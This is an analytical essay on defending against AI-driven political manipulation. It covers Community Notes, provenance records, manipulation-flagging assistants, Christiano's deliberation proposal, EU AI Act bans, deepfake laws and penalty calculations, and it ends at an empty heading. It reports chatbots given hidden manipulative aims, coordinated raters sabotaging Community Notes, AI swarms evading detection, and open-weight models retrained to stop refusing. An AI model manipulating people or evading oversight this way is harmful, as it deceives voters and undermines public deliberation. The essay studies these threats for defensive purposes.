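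People can learn to recognise a manipulation technique without getting better at judging what is true. In its review of earlier research, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in total. Training against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but they became better at telling true from false only if the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy. However, a meta-analysis of 33 experiments found that such training improved people's judgement without making them distrust everything.

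AI conversations are a harder test, because the persuader can adapt its case to each listener. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) briefly warned some participants, before a chatbot tried to change their political views, that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in participants' attitudes by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

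This result is very close to the 50% threshold in the payoff example. If the warning reduced a lone manipulator's gain in supporters by the same proportion, the manipulator's payoff would be about 50.2, compared with 50 for honesty. At the ends of the confidence interval, the manipulator's payoff would be 51.3 or 49.1. These figures illustrate only the size of effect needed, since a change in attitude is not the same as a vote. The chatbots in the study were trying to persuade people but did not necessarily manipulate them, so the warning may have weakened good arguments as well as bad ones. The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, but Orchinik and Rand have not yet tested its effect on persuasion for socially beneficial ends.

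*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a different kind of lesson, in which participants learned about AI by playing the part of a language model in training. Afterwards, AI persuaded them less often, whether its aims in the scenario were ethical or not.

This matters in the earlier model of competing values, where the right side wins an honest debate with probability 0.65 and a lone manipulator wins with probability 0.7. Suppose a warning makes people equally sceptical of everyone, moving both probabilities halfway towards 0.5. The right side then wins an honest debate with probability 0.575 and a lone manipulator wins with probability 0.6. The outcome is more random, but a faction still has reason to manipulate first if it is more than 87.5% sure of being right, as before. If the warning instead affects only manipulation, a lone manipulator still wins with probability 0.6, but the right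 side wins an honest debate with probability 0.65. Even a faction certain of its values then has no reason to manipulate an honest rival.

A faction can also give warnings that serve its own interests. The opponents could warn farmers that animal advocates use distressing images to manipulate people. That might be true, but the warning could lead farmers to dismiss accurate footage. Barnes worried that people who feared manipulation by AI would keep themselves and their children away from anything that conflicted with their ideology. A general warning about selective evidence at least covers paltering, but it can't identify which studies are missing.

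### Notes from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a system on X, lets volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. A simple majority could vote for whatever suited its politics, so the system looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. According to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, its algorithm models each rating as

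μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the rater's own leniency, i_n is the note's helpfulness, and f_u and f_n are the leanings of the rater and the note. If only people on one side like a note, the algorithm attributes their approval to f_u f_n. If both sides like it, the algorithm raises its estimate of i_n. As a basic rule, X displays a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

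Community Notes seem to work when people see them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62%. But Truong and colleagues report that only 8.3% of notes submitted up to January 2025 reached the public, after an average delay of 26 hours, by which time most of a post's audience has usually already seen it.

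AI is now speeding up the writing of notes. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, while human volunteers still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that AI writers have helped raise the daily number of helpful notes by 86%. Their own system wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed in June 2026. In February 2026, X also began letting Grok draft notes for volunteers to refine, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). But AI tools that answer questions on X may be drawing people away from Community Notes. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* cites preliminary evidence that people used Community Notes less after Grok and Perplexity began doing this.

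A faction could attack the ratings without writing any false notes. Truong and colleagues ran the published algorithm on simulated ratings and added volunteers who deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system blocked every helpful note. Its filter for unreliable raters failed because the saboteurs had already shifted the consensus it uses to identify them. Coordinated groups of 5% to 20% of raters could block selected notes. Even when every simulated rater was honest, the algorithm usually withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes. Because the ratings were simulated, the study shows how the system could fail but doesn't measure how often factions attack it.

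Notes can counter paltering better than true-or-false verdicts can, because they can supply what a post left out. A note under the opponents' post about long-lived caged hens could link to the other ten studies. But it would appear only if people on both sides found it helpful, and in a dispute about values they may disagree about which omissions matter. Miller and colleagues' AI note-writing system uses volunteers' past ratings to predict which notes they will approve, so it may learn to avoid accurate notes that one side dislikes. Community Notes also works only on public posts, so it cannot correct anything an AI persuader tells someone in private.

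### Records of origin and proof of personhood

A provenance record is a digital history attached to a photograph or video. The camera signs the file with a cryptographic key when it records the scene, and editing software can add a signed description of each change. Anyone can then check whether the file has changed since the last signature. Provenance records would make it harder to pass off an AI-generated video of a farm as real footage.

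The record shows where a file came from, but not whether it gives a fair picture. If the advocates staged cruelty in a real barn, their camera would sign the footage as usual. Genuine footage of the worst plant in the country would also have a valid record, even if a narrator presented it as typical. A missing record proves little, since many honest people use older cameras or lose the record when they copy a file. An undercover investigator may remove the record to avoid being identified. If viewers learned to distrust unsigned video, a farming lobby could more easily dismiss her evidence.

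Written arguments can't carry a camera's digital signature, so one alternative is software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* describes such detectors as better than ever but expresses doubt that this will last if AI systems can keep revising their text until it passes.

Proof of personhood addresses the problem of fake crowds. An organisation checks that someone is a real person who has not already registered, then issues a credential. With suitable cryptography, the holder can prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing who they are. To sabotage Community Notes, a faction would then have to recruit thousands of real people instead of opening thousands of accounts.

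But a real person can sell a credential or paste in whatever an AI persuader has written. The people behind the Dry Alabama page could have proved that they were human, and their readers would still have thought they were Baptist teetotallers. The credential also doesn't restrict a chatbot that admits to being one. A government or company that issues credentials could refuse them to its critics, which might give one faction the power to silence real people.

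### Assistants that flag manipulation

A personal assistant could watch a conversation with another AI and alert the user to manipulation as it happens. Barnes's filters were an early form of this idea, and two studies have now tested versions of it.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone towards risky investments. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants received a warning that it might be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a tag on each reply that used a manipulative tactic, which they could open to see the relevant phrase, the tactic and the likely aim. Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale without the warning and tags, compared with 3.3 points with them.

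That is far above the 50% threshold, but the tool had an advantage no real defender would have. The manipulative chatbot recorded which tactic it was about to use before it wrote each reply, and the tool displayed this plan. Smith and colleagues had also tried to detect manipulation from the text alone. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, two of the researchers scored between 0.35 and 0.49 with each other, depending on the label, while an AI classifier scored no more than 0.11 with them. Better classifiers may improve on this, but they will have difficulty learning a distinction that trained people often disagree about.

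Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a browser-based defence that had no access to the manipulator's plan. It used its own classifier to look for flattery, favouritism towards a brand and other manipulative patterns. They tested it on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a presentation. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced the share of slanted recommendations that users followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. That reduction of about a quarter would not remove the incentive to manipulate in the payoff example. A version that also required users to type a response had no significant effect, and neither did briefing them in advance. With only about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

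Users hardly ever noticed the manipulation. Across the experiment, 80% never flagged a manipulative reply, and the warnings that worked did not make people report greater awareness of it. A defence can apparently change what people do without teaching them to recognise manipulation, which makes them dependent on whoever runs the defence.

Both studies tested fairly recognisable tactics such as flattery and emotional pressure. To catch paltering, an assistant would have to search for evidence the other AI had left out and decide which omissions mattered. In the dispute over cages, that means deciding how much weight each study deserves, which is what the factions are arguing about. If the advocates supplied the assistant, it might flag every appeal to farmers' livelihoods as emotional pressure but let pictures of injured hens through. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite research in which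 faulty monitors drew people away from accurate information.

In one of Barnes's scenarios, an assistant earns a person's trust by being right about everyday matters they can check, and the person comes to rely on it for matters they can't. They let it summarise the news and decide what they see. Any faction that controlled such an assistant would not need a separate persuader.

Competing assistants might expose one another's distortions. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* doubts that this will happen automatically, because a rival AI must be both able to detect a lie and willing to report it. People who watch two trusted systems contradict each other may side with one for no good reason, or stop trusting both. The essay adds that people who check everything an AI tells them will work more slowly than people who trust it, so those who protect themselves may be at a competitive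 disadvantage.

### Letting AI compete while people deliberate

All these tools leave the contest for people's opinions in place and try to make it fairer. In 2021, Paul Christiano proposed a more radical defence, separating people's thinking about what they want from the struggle for power. He calls the thinking deliberation, which includes learning about the world, talking to others and settling disagreements. He calls the struggle competition, which includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. He worries that competition pushes people to adopt whatever ideology spreads best instead of views they really believe.

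People could protect deliberation by agreeing to stop competing until they had finished it. Christiano considers this a tall order, since they would also have to halt any economic development that might give one side an advantage later. He proposes instead that competition and deliberation continue at the same time, with different participants:

1. Two people, Alice and Bob, each delegate to an AI system that reliably does what its owner intends.
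2. These delegates earn money, defend their owners and compete for resources.
3. Alice and Bob meanwhile think and talk at their own pace.
4. Once they know what they want, they tell their delegates to use the accumulated resources for it.

In the ideal case, Alice loses nothing by taking decades to make up her mind, and the state of the competition does not affect her conclusions.

Christiano recognises that persuasion doesn't fit this division. Alice needs to talk to Bob because he knows things she doesn't and may have good arguments she would never have thought of, but talking also lets Bob mislead her or play on her fears. Each of them also has a reason to become smarter faster than the other, to gain an advantage in manipulation, and this undermines the patient reflection the arrangement was meant to protect. One reader of the proposal pointed out that a delegate who does whatever Alice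 intends makes her intentions a target, because anyone who changes them gains control of everything the delegate has acquired.

The animal advocates and their opponents would find the separation even harder because they are competing for supporters, so their contest takes place within the deliberation of millions of people. They could have AI delegates manage their money, but a delegate that campaigned for votes would be another AI persuader.

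Christiano suggests some partial remedies and expects the result to be messy. One is for Alice and Bob to deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time. This stops them from manipulating each other, but also from learning from each other. When they meet again, each has to worry that the other has spent the time preparing to exploit them. Christiano suggests they might share detailed records of what they did while apart, though he calls this kind of solution exotic.

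The other remedy is an early agreement not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation. A whole society could adopt such rules, or it could divide into communities that each had their own. Christiano thinks people may need to agree fairly soon if they begin to suspect one another of manipulation. Agreeing early is also easier because nobody yet knows who will end up with more power. But limits on persuasion would hurt anyone who has a large advertising budget or does well in shouting matches, and these people may try to use their advantage before the limits take effect. The agreement would also need a definition of manipulation and a means of enforcement. Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose earlier comments inspired much of Christiano's thinking on persuasion, thought almost nobody was working on either.

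Dai mainly objects that persuasion may become powerful enough to block deliberation altogether. He asked how Alice could know whether Bob, or Bob's AI, was arguing in good faith. Small groups whose members trusted one another could still think together, but outsiders' mistrust would stop them from passing on what they had learned. Suppose a few farmers and animal advocates spent years together and found a compromise that both sides would endorse if they understood it. The rest of the country would see only a polished argument from strangers, which a manipulator would also produce.

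Christiano largely accepted this concern and agreed that groups have no sharp line between deliberation and competition. The concern is weaker for claims that outsiders can check. The group could publish its data on hens' injuries, and hostile researchers could repeat the measurements without trusting anyone. The group could not easily do the same for a moral insight that depended on years of conversation. A contest of values requires both factual and moral agreement, but in that world factual agreement might spread across society while moral agreement remained within small groups.

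Christiano also worries that separation could protect people too well, because competition now limits how badly they can reason. A community that keeps making factual errors usually loses ground to better-informed rivals. If AI delegates protected its wealth whatever its members believed, it could keep making the same errors indefinitely and then devote enormous resources to a senseless project. A careful group could look for choices that would make it lose in open competition and ask whether it still endorsed them, but Christiano doubts that most people are disciplined enough.

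Dai was more pessimistic. He suggested that the European Enlightenment's habits of good reasoning spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to keep up, and that they might decay without such pressure. He thought that failures of deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He thought competitive pressure might halve the first loss but would do little about the second. Both men's figures were guesses, and neither could point to a society that had tried anything like the separation.

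Christiano hopes to keep some of the discipline of competition by confining it to safer forms. For example, he would rather see states compete to be good places to live than fight wars. The factions could similarly let neighbouring regions adopt different farming laws, then compare the results. People could move to the region they preferred, but because hens could not, the comparison would test only part of what the factions disagree about.

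## The case for enforceable bans on manipulation

A society that wants rival factions to compete only in safe ways must be able to stop the factions that prefer dangerous methods. A faction with weak arguments has good reason to reject pacts and norms, which bind only those who accept them, but a law applies to it regardless. Even Matt Osborne, the activist who worked on the Dry Alabama page, wanted the law to forbid what he was doing.

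### How large the penalty must be

In the original game, manipulation gains a faction 5 points whatever its rival does. If the authorities punish a manipulator with probability q and the penalty is F points, honesty is the better choice when qF is greater than 5. With a 10% chance of punishment, the penalty has to exceed 50 points, which is as much as an honest faction earns in a round. A larger gain from manipulation would require a larger penalty.

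| Situation | Gain from being the only manipulator | Minimum fine at 10% detection | Minimum fine at 2% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 5 | 50 | 250 |
| Defensive tools block 40% of the extra supporters | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Faction that would win only 35 supporters honestly | 20 | 200 | 1,000 |

A faction like the one in the bottom row would refuse a pact. A ban can still bind it, but the faction may be unable to pay the fine.

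Retaliation between rivals also has to take at least 5/q points from a cheat. But a legal penalty falls on the manipulator instead of the voters, and it works even if the factions never compete again. It can therefore deter manipulation in a round that both sides know is the last, as long as the authorities can still collect afterwards. If a manipulator has an even chance of taking control before a court can act, the fine has to exceed 100 points instead of 50. It probably has to be higher still, because permanent control is likely worth more than the ordinary gain of 5.

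Weaker penalties can still help in the assurance game, where a faction had to be 62.5% confident of its rival's honesty before choosing honesty itself. A fine of 20 points with a 10% chance of detection, an average loss of 2 points for a manipulator, lowers that threshold to 37.5%. Two factions that were each 60% confident of the other's honesty would now both stay honest.

### What the EU's ban requires

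Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act forbids certain kinds of manipulation by AI. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, later amendments extended it to manipulative and deceptive techniques, to harm suffered by groups, and to effects that nobody intended. In the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

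1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

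The ban thus covers both a company that sells an AI persuader and a faction that uses one. It exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but not those acting for a professional organisation.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Manipulative ones undermine people's free choice, often by exploiting their biases or vulnerabilities. No human has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". A chatbot can break the rule if it learned manipulative habits from training data or from rewards for success. The guidelines therefore avoid the philosophers' dispute over whether an algorithm can manipulate anyone if it simply keeps what works. They exempt incidental manipulation if the supplier took suitable precautions.

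To establish distortion, an authority has to show only that the technique was likely to change people's behaviour, not that it did. The authority usually asks how an average member of the target group would respond, but if a system tailors its message to one person, it may consider the effect on that person instead. An AI persuader can therefore break the rule even if its message would leave most people unmoved.

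The Act doesn't define significant harm. The guidelines tell authorities to consider how severe the harm is, how many people suffer it, how vulnerable they are and how long it lasts. Permanent harm typically qualifies. But because the fines are so high, the guidelines also tell authorities to interpret all the prohibitions narrowly.

### Whether the ban reaches persuasion about values

Changing people's values by deceit is not enough to break the rule. Under the guidelines, a technique can distort opinions and beliefs, but the rule applies only if a decision and significant harm follow. Suppose the advocates' chatbot shows voters a staged video of injured hens, and some of them vote to ban cages as a result. The video is deceptive and the vote is a decision, but the voters have lost neither health nor money. Recital 29, which explains the rule in the Act's preamble, refers to harm to "physical,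 psychological health or financial interests" in the edition published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The guidelines say that wider harm to society may compound these effects in some cases, but they don't clearly treat a distorted vote as sufficient harm in itself.

Farmers might have a better claim than the voters. The law counts harm to other people, and farmers who had to replace their barns could lose a lot of money. An authority would have to trace that loss from the video through the votes and the legislature to the farm. Hens have no claim because they are not persons. If the opponents used fabricated footage of contented hens to defeat the same law, the suffering that followed would not count. On this reading, the harm test favours one faction, because it protects interests that the law already recognises and the factions disagree about which interests the law should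 recognise.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) examined 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. A significant number involved political disinformation. The report concludes that the regulation's ban on manipulation may cover some of these systems if they meet all its conditions. During the consultation, someone proposed banning AI-generated personas for political messaging, but the Commission did not think they met the threshold for a ban.

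AI systems intended to influence elections or how people vote belong to a lower category, called high-risk. Companies may sell such systems if they meet certain requirements, which will not apply until December 2027. The Commission planned further guidance on whether some disinformation systems belong in this category.

Lawmakers have been more willing to ban particular kinds of content. The Commission concluded that Article 5(1)(a) did not cover AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and the EU added a specific ban on these systems. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). An authority can recognise such an image without deciding how it affected anyone's judgement, which is the hard part of any case about political persuasion.

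### Fines and enforcement

Anyone who breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or, for a business, 7% of its annual worldwide turnover if that is higher. For smaller businesses, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

These ceilings deter less than their size suggests if offences often go undetected. If the authorities catch one offence in ten, a maximum fine of 7% of turnover deters a large company only from offences worth less than 0.7% of its turnover. A small political consultancy with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, an average of €14,000 per offence at the same detection rate, and a wealthy client could easily pay it more than that. National authorities can also order a supplier to correct or withdraw an AI system, generally within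 15 working days. An order that takes effect before a vote may matter more to a faction than a fine years later.

The ban has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only in August 2026. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) notes that, as of March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only 8 of the 27 member states. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to AI models for evaluation and require corrections.

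The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes requests to model developers about the safety and security of their models and their use of training data. If a faction built a persuader on another company's model, a national authority would normally handle the case. The ban on manipulation is therefore almost untested, and nobody can yet estimate q realistically.

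Another part of the Act, Article 50, may prove easier to enforce because an authority doesn't have to prove significant harm. It requires suppliers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI, and it requires labels on deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. Since August 2026, a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. However, a chatbot that discloses it is AI can still mislead people about hens.

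### Bans on election deepfakes

Election laws can avoid the harm test by banning a particular kind of material during a campaign. In February 2024, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person depicted has consented. The same rules require campaigns to disclose their use of chatbots and forbid using them to impersonate the candidate or another real person. A candidate who uses a banned deepfake can lose their registration or, if elected, their office.

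Disqualification has an advantage over a fixed fine because it takes away what the manipulator was trying to win. In the original game, a 10% chance of losing its whole payoff lowers a lone manipulator's average from 55 to 49.5, just below the 50 it would get by staying honest. But if its rival is already manipulating, a faction averages 36 by manipulating too and 35 by staying honest. On these figures, the threat of disqualification turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which two honest factions have reason to stay honest but neither of two manipulators gains by stopping first.

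A South Korean law in force since January 2024 bans realistic deepfakes in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, even if they carry a label. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won. The National Election Commission found 129 violations between 29 January and 16 February 2024. This shows that officials were looking for violations, but not what share they caught, because nobody knows how many they missed. Officials can search public posts far more easily than private conversations with an AI persuader.

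In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech leaves much less room for such laws. *Kohls v. Bonta* concerned two laws that California passed in 2024, after Christopher Kohls published a parody in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. One law let candidates and recipients of materially deceptive election content sue its distributors. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content.

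Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck down both laws in August 2025. He held that the law on deceptive content violated the First Amendment and that the law on platforms conflicted with a federal statute that protects them from liability for what users post. He reasoned in part that people can answer deceptive speech with more speech. That remedy works better for a public video like Kohls's than for a private conversation, which rivals never hear and so can't answer.

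Election deepfake laws also cover only a small part of a contest over values. They would not stop a chatbot from showing people fabricated footage of hens in the years between elections, and by the time the campaign began, voters would already believe it.

### Rules set by AI developers

AI companies can forbid uses that are still legal. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies ban political campaigning and lobbying. The company's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, allows general political persuasion but not attempts to manipulate particular people or groups by exploiting their characteristics. Anthropic had a broad rule against campaign content until September 2025, when it began to permit ordinary political advocacy while still forbidding deceptive campaigning and the targeting of voters.

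A company can examine conversations on its own servers, so it may notice manipulation that no election official would see. Its main penalty, closing the offender's account, is weak because the faction can open another or go to a competitor whose models more readily produce misleading content. A broad rule can also burden honest factions most. If the animal advocates obey a ban on all campaigning, they can't use the company's models even to summarise the veterinary evidence, while opponents who ignore the ban can use the models until someone catches them. A rule against deception avoids this problem, but the company then has to decide what is deceptive.

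These rules have little effect on open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters that determine how the model behaves. A faction can copy such a model to its own computers, train it to stop refusing requests and run it where the developer can't observe it. Article 5 still applies, since the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices. But an order to withdraw a model does not delete the copies people have already made.

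### Covert and foreign manipulators

In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) warn that banning companies from using persuasive AI may shift persuasive power to states and criminals. A country might then restrain its own factions while foreign agencies continued to deceive the same voters. A faction's opponents could even benefit from a foreign campaign they had neither paid for nor requested.

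Such campaigns may also become harder to detect. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes large groups of AI agents that pose as separate people and coordinate what they say. Older detection methods look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, which the agents can avoid by varying their language and posting times.

Past operations give less cause for alarm. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the material and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They forecast that AI will remove the limits that human labour placed on such operations.

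A country can still enforce a domestic ban against people within its reach. For example, it could punish advocates who hired a foreign firm to run fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues also want governments to regulate the commercial market in influence operations, where coordinated campaigns are sold at low prices. They propose a UN-backed AI Influence Observatory that would combine reports from platforms and civil society and publish verified incidents. The observatory could raise q, the chance of detection in the penalty calculation, but governments would still have to impose the penalty.

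### Agreements between hostile states

States have tried before to restrain one another's propaganda. The International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace, concluded in Geneva in 1936 under the League of Nations, required its members to prevent broadcasts that incited war or encouraged unrest in another member's territory. If a broadcast was likely to damage international understanding through claims the broadcaster knew or should have known were false, members had to stop it and correct the claims as soon as possible. Members could take disputes to arbitration or to the international court.

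The treaty entered into force in 1938, but Nazi Germany, Italy and Japan, the states that most needed restraining, never joined. Violations were comparatively easy to detect, since anyone in range with a radio could listen, but the treaty had no penalty comparable to a fine. In the calculation's terms, q was high but F was close to zero.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty but declared that it did not affect any right the country had to take reciprocal measures while a dispute was being settled. A ban on false broadcasts can also appeal to a government that wants to block accurate ones. The Soviet Union ratified the convention only in 1983, when it was jamming Western radio stations. By 1985 the Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain had all withdrawn.

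MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could make contracts between factions unbreakable. This would matter a great deal because, in their Forethought essay, they consider trade or compromise the most likely way to reach a mostly great future. Two factions might, for instance, build an AI system together, check that it would faithfully carry out their agreement, and give it the power to inspect both sides' persuaders and penalise violations. The system would supply the inspectors and penalties that the 1936 treaty lacked.

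Even an unbreakable contract would not bind a faction that refused to sign, and a faction that was winning by manipulation would have reason to refuse. AI persuaders already exist, so factions may manipulate the public for years before they can make such a contract, then bargain from the positions they have gained. They would also have to define manipulation in advance, and the contract might make any mistake in that definition permanent, whereas a later parliament can correct a mistake in an ordinary law.

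### Who decides what counts as manipulation

The power to define manipulation is itself valuable. If the opponents win control of the regulator and use it to punish only the advocates, the opponents can manipulate freely and get 55 points, while the advocates have to stay honest and get 35. This 20-point gap is four times the original gain from manipulation, so a ban could make the factions fight hardest over who runs the regulator.

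Without a ban, both sides manipulate and the advocates get 40 points. If c is the probability that the opponents will capture the regulator, a ban gives the advocates an average of 50(1 − c) + 35c, or 50 − 15c. This is more than 40 if c is below two thirds. But a hostile regulator could also punish honest campaigning. If the advocates lost another 20 points that way, they would support a ban only if c were below about 29%.

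Campaigners against factory farming have already faced laws of this kind. After an undercover investigator filmed workers abusing cows at an Idaho dairy, the state made it a crime in 2014 to enter a farm by misrepresentation or to film its operations without permission. The dairy industry's trade association had drafted the bill. The law banned some deception, but it also protected farms from accurate footage. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down the provisions on filming and on lying to gain entry, but upheld others, including a ban on lying to get a job with intent to harm the farm.

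A regulator can suppress speech without convicting anyone. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned billboards claiming that an Ohio congressman had voted for taxpayer-funded abortion. The billboard owner refused to put them up after the congressman's lawyer threatened legal action. The congressman also complained to the Ohio Elections Commission under a state law against false campaign statements. The claim's truth depended on how one read a health insurance law. A federal appeals court struck down the Ohio law in February 2016, more than five years after the election.

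Defenders of a ban can point out that the courts eventually corrected both laws. They can also propose that factions jointly appoint the judges, require agreement from members with opposing views, and let the ban expire unless a later parliament renews it. These safeguards reduce the risk of capture, but they make convictions slower and rarer, which lowers q. They offer no protection if one faction achieves lock-in before a court hears an appeal.

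Narrow rules are harder to abuse, but they allow people to mislead with true statements. Under a ban on false statements, the opponents could still publicise their one favourable study of caged hens and omit the other ten. The European Commission's guidelines point towards a broader standard, citing a consumer-law ruling that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. A regulator applying that standard to politics would have to decide which omissions mattered, and a faction that controlled the regulator could find an important omission in almost anything its rivals published.

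### The cost to honest advocates

Mistaken penalties can make even an independent regulator do more harm than good. If it fines manipulators with probability q and honest factions with probability f, manipulating raises the chance of a fine by only q − f, so the fine must exceed 5/(q − f). With a 10% chance of fining a manipulator and a 5% chance of fining an honest faction, the fine must be at least 100 points. An honest faction then loses an average of 5 points a round and gets 45, which is still better than the 40 from mutual manipulation. If f rises to 8%, the fine must be at least 250 and an honest faction's average falls to 30, so both factions would do better with no ban. With these payoffs, the ban helps them only if f is less than two thirds of q.

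Honest groups can also lose a way to reach people when companies decide a law is too hard to obey. An EU regulation on political advertising requires advertisers to get explicit consent before using personal data to target people online, and to disclose how they target them. Meta stopped accepting political and social-issue ads in the EU in October 2025, saying the requirements were unworkable. Honest animal charities could no longer run such ads on Facebook there, and neither could groups that would have misled people.

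Some countries accept this drawback to have a rule that doesn't require anyone to judge whether a claim is true. Britain bans all paid political advertising on television and radio. The ban stopped the campaign group Animal Defenders International from broadcasting an advertisement that showed a girl and then a chimpanzee in the same cage. The group objected that commercial advertisers could still use animals. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight, partly because the group could still campaign in other media.

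A similar rule for AI might forbid all political persuasion by chatbots, honest or not. The regulator would not have to decide which study of hens mattered, so a faction would gain less by capturing the regulator. But the rule would also stop the advocates from using honest AI persuaders to answer a rival's lies. This would harm the advocates more than it would harm a rival that already had the support of newspapers and television, because few people might hear the advocates' case any other way.

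## What honesty costs against rivals who manipulate

A faction might refuse to use AI persuaders, or it might use them but forbid them to state falsehoods. These two restrictions may not disadvantage it equally. It might also forbid paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Honest persuasion rules out both falsehoods and paltering, but it is compatible with using AI.

Each restriction sets a faction back by the amount it would gain by dropping that restriction, which is usually less than the total harm its rival does. In the original game, the advocates lose 15 points when only their opponents manipulate, but manipulating in return would win back only 5 of them. Estimating this loss from an experiment requires comparing a persuader with a restricted version of itself, not with a lying opponent.

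### Doing without AI persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 participants. In most of the experiments, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international contest. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

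The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI normally answered within a second, in about 294 words, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The gap between the AI and the coached debaters closed only when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Under those limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

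A faction that gives up AI can't easily make up the difference by hiring better speakers. In one experiment, professional fundraisers persuaded people to give an extra 6.6 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while AI persuaded them to give an extra 21.3 pence. The fundraisers earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation costs about £33 in wages. An AI can hold thousands of conversations at once.

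How much this matters in a real campaign depends on how many people will discuss politics with a chatbot for 15 minutes without being paid. A faction without AI loses little if few people will, but if many will, it loses far more than you would expect from the 4.6-point gap, because it can't reach most of them.

An honest faction would probably lose little persuasive power by disclosing its use of AI. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive.

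The AI's speed is harder to reconcile with honesty, because someone who receives 37 claims in 14 minutes has about 23 seconds to check each one. If the animal advocates slowed their persuader down so that people could keep up, they might lose all of its advantage over a good human debater, or they might keep some of it by sending sources for people to check later. We can't tell which from the experiment, because it made the AI's messages shorter and slower at the same time.

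### Refusing to state falsehoods

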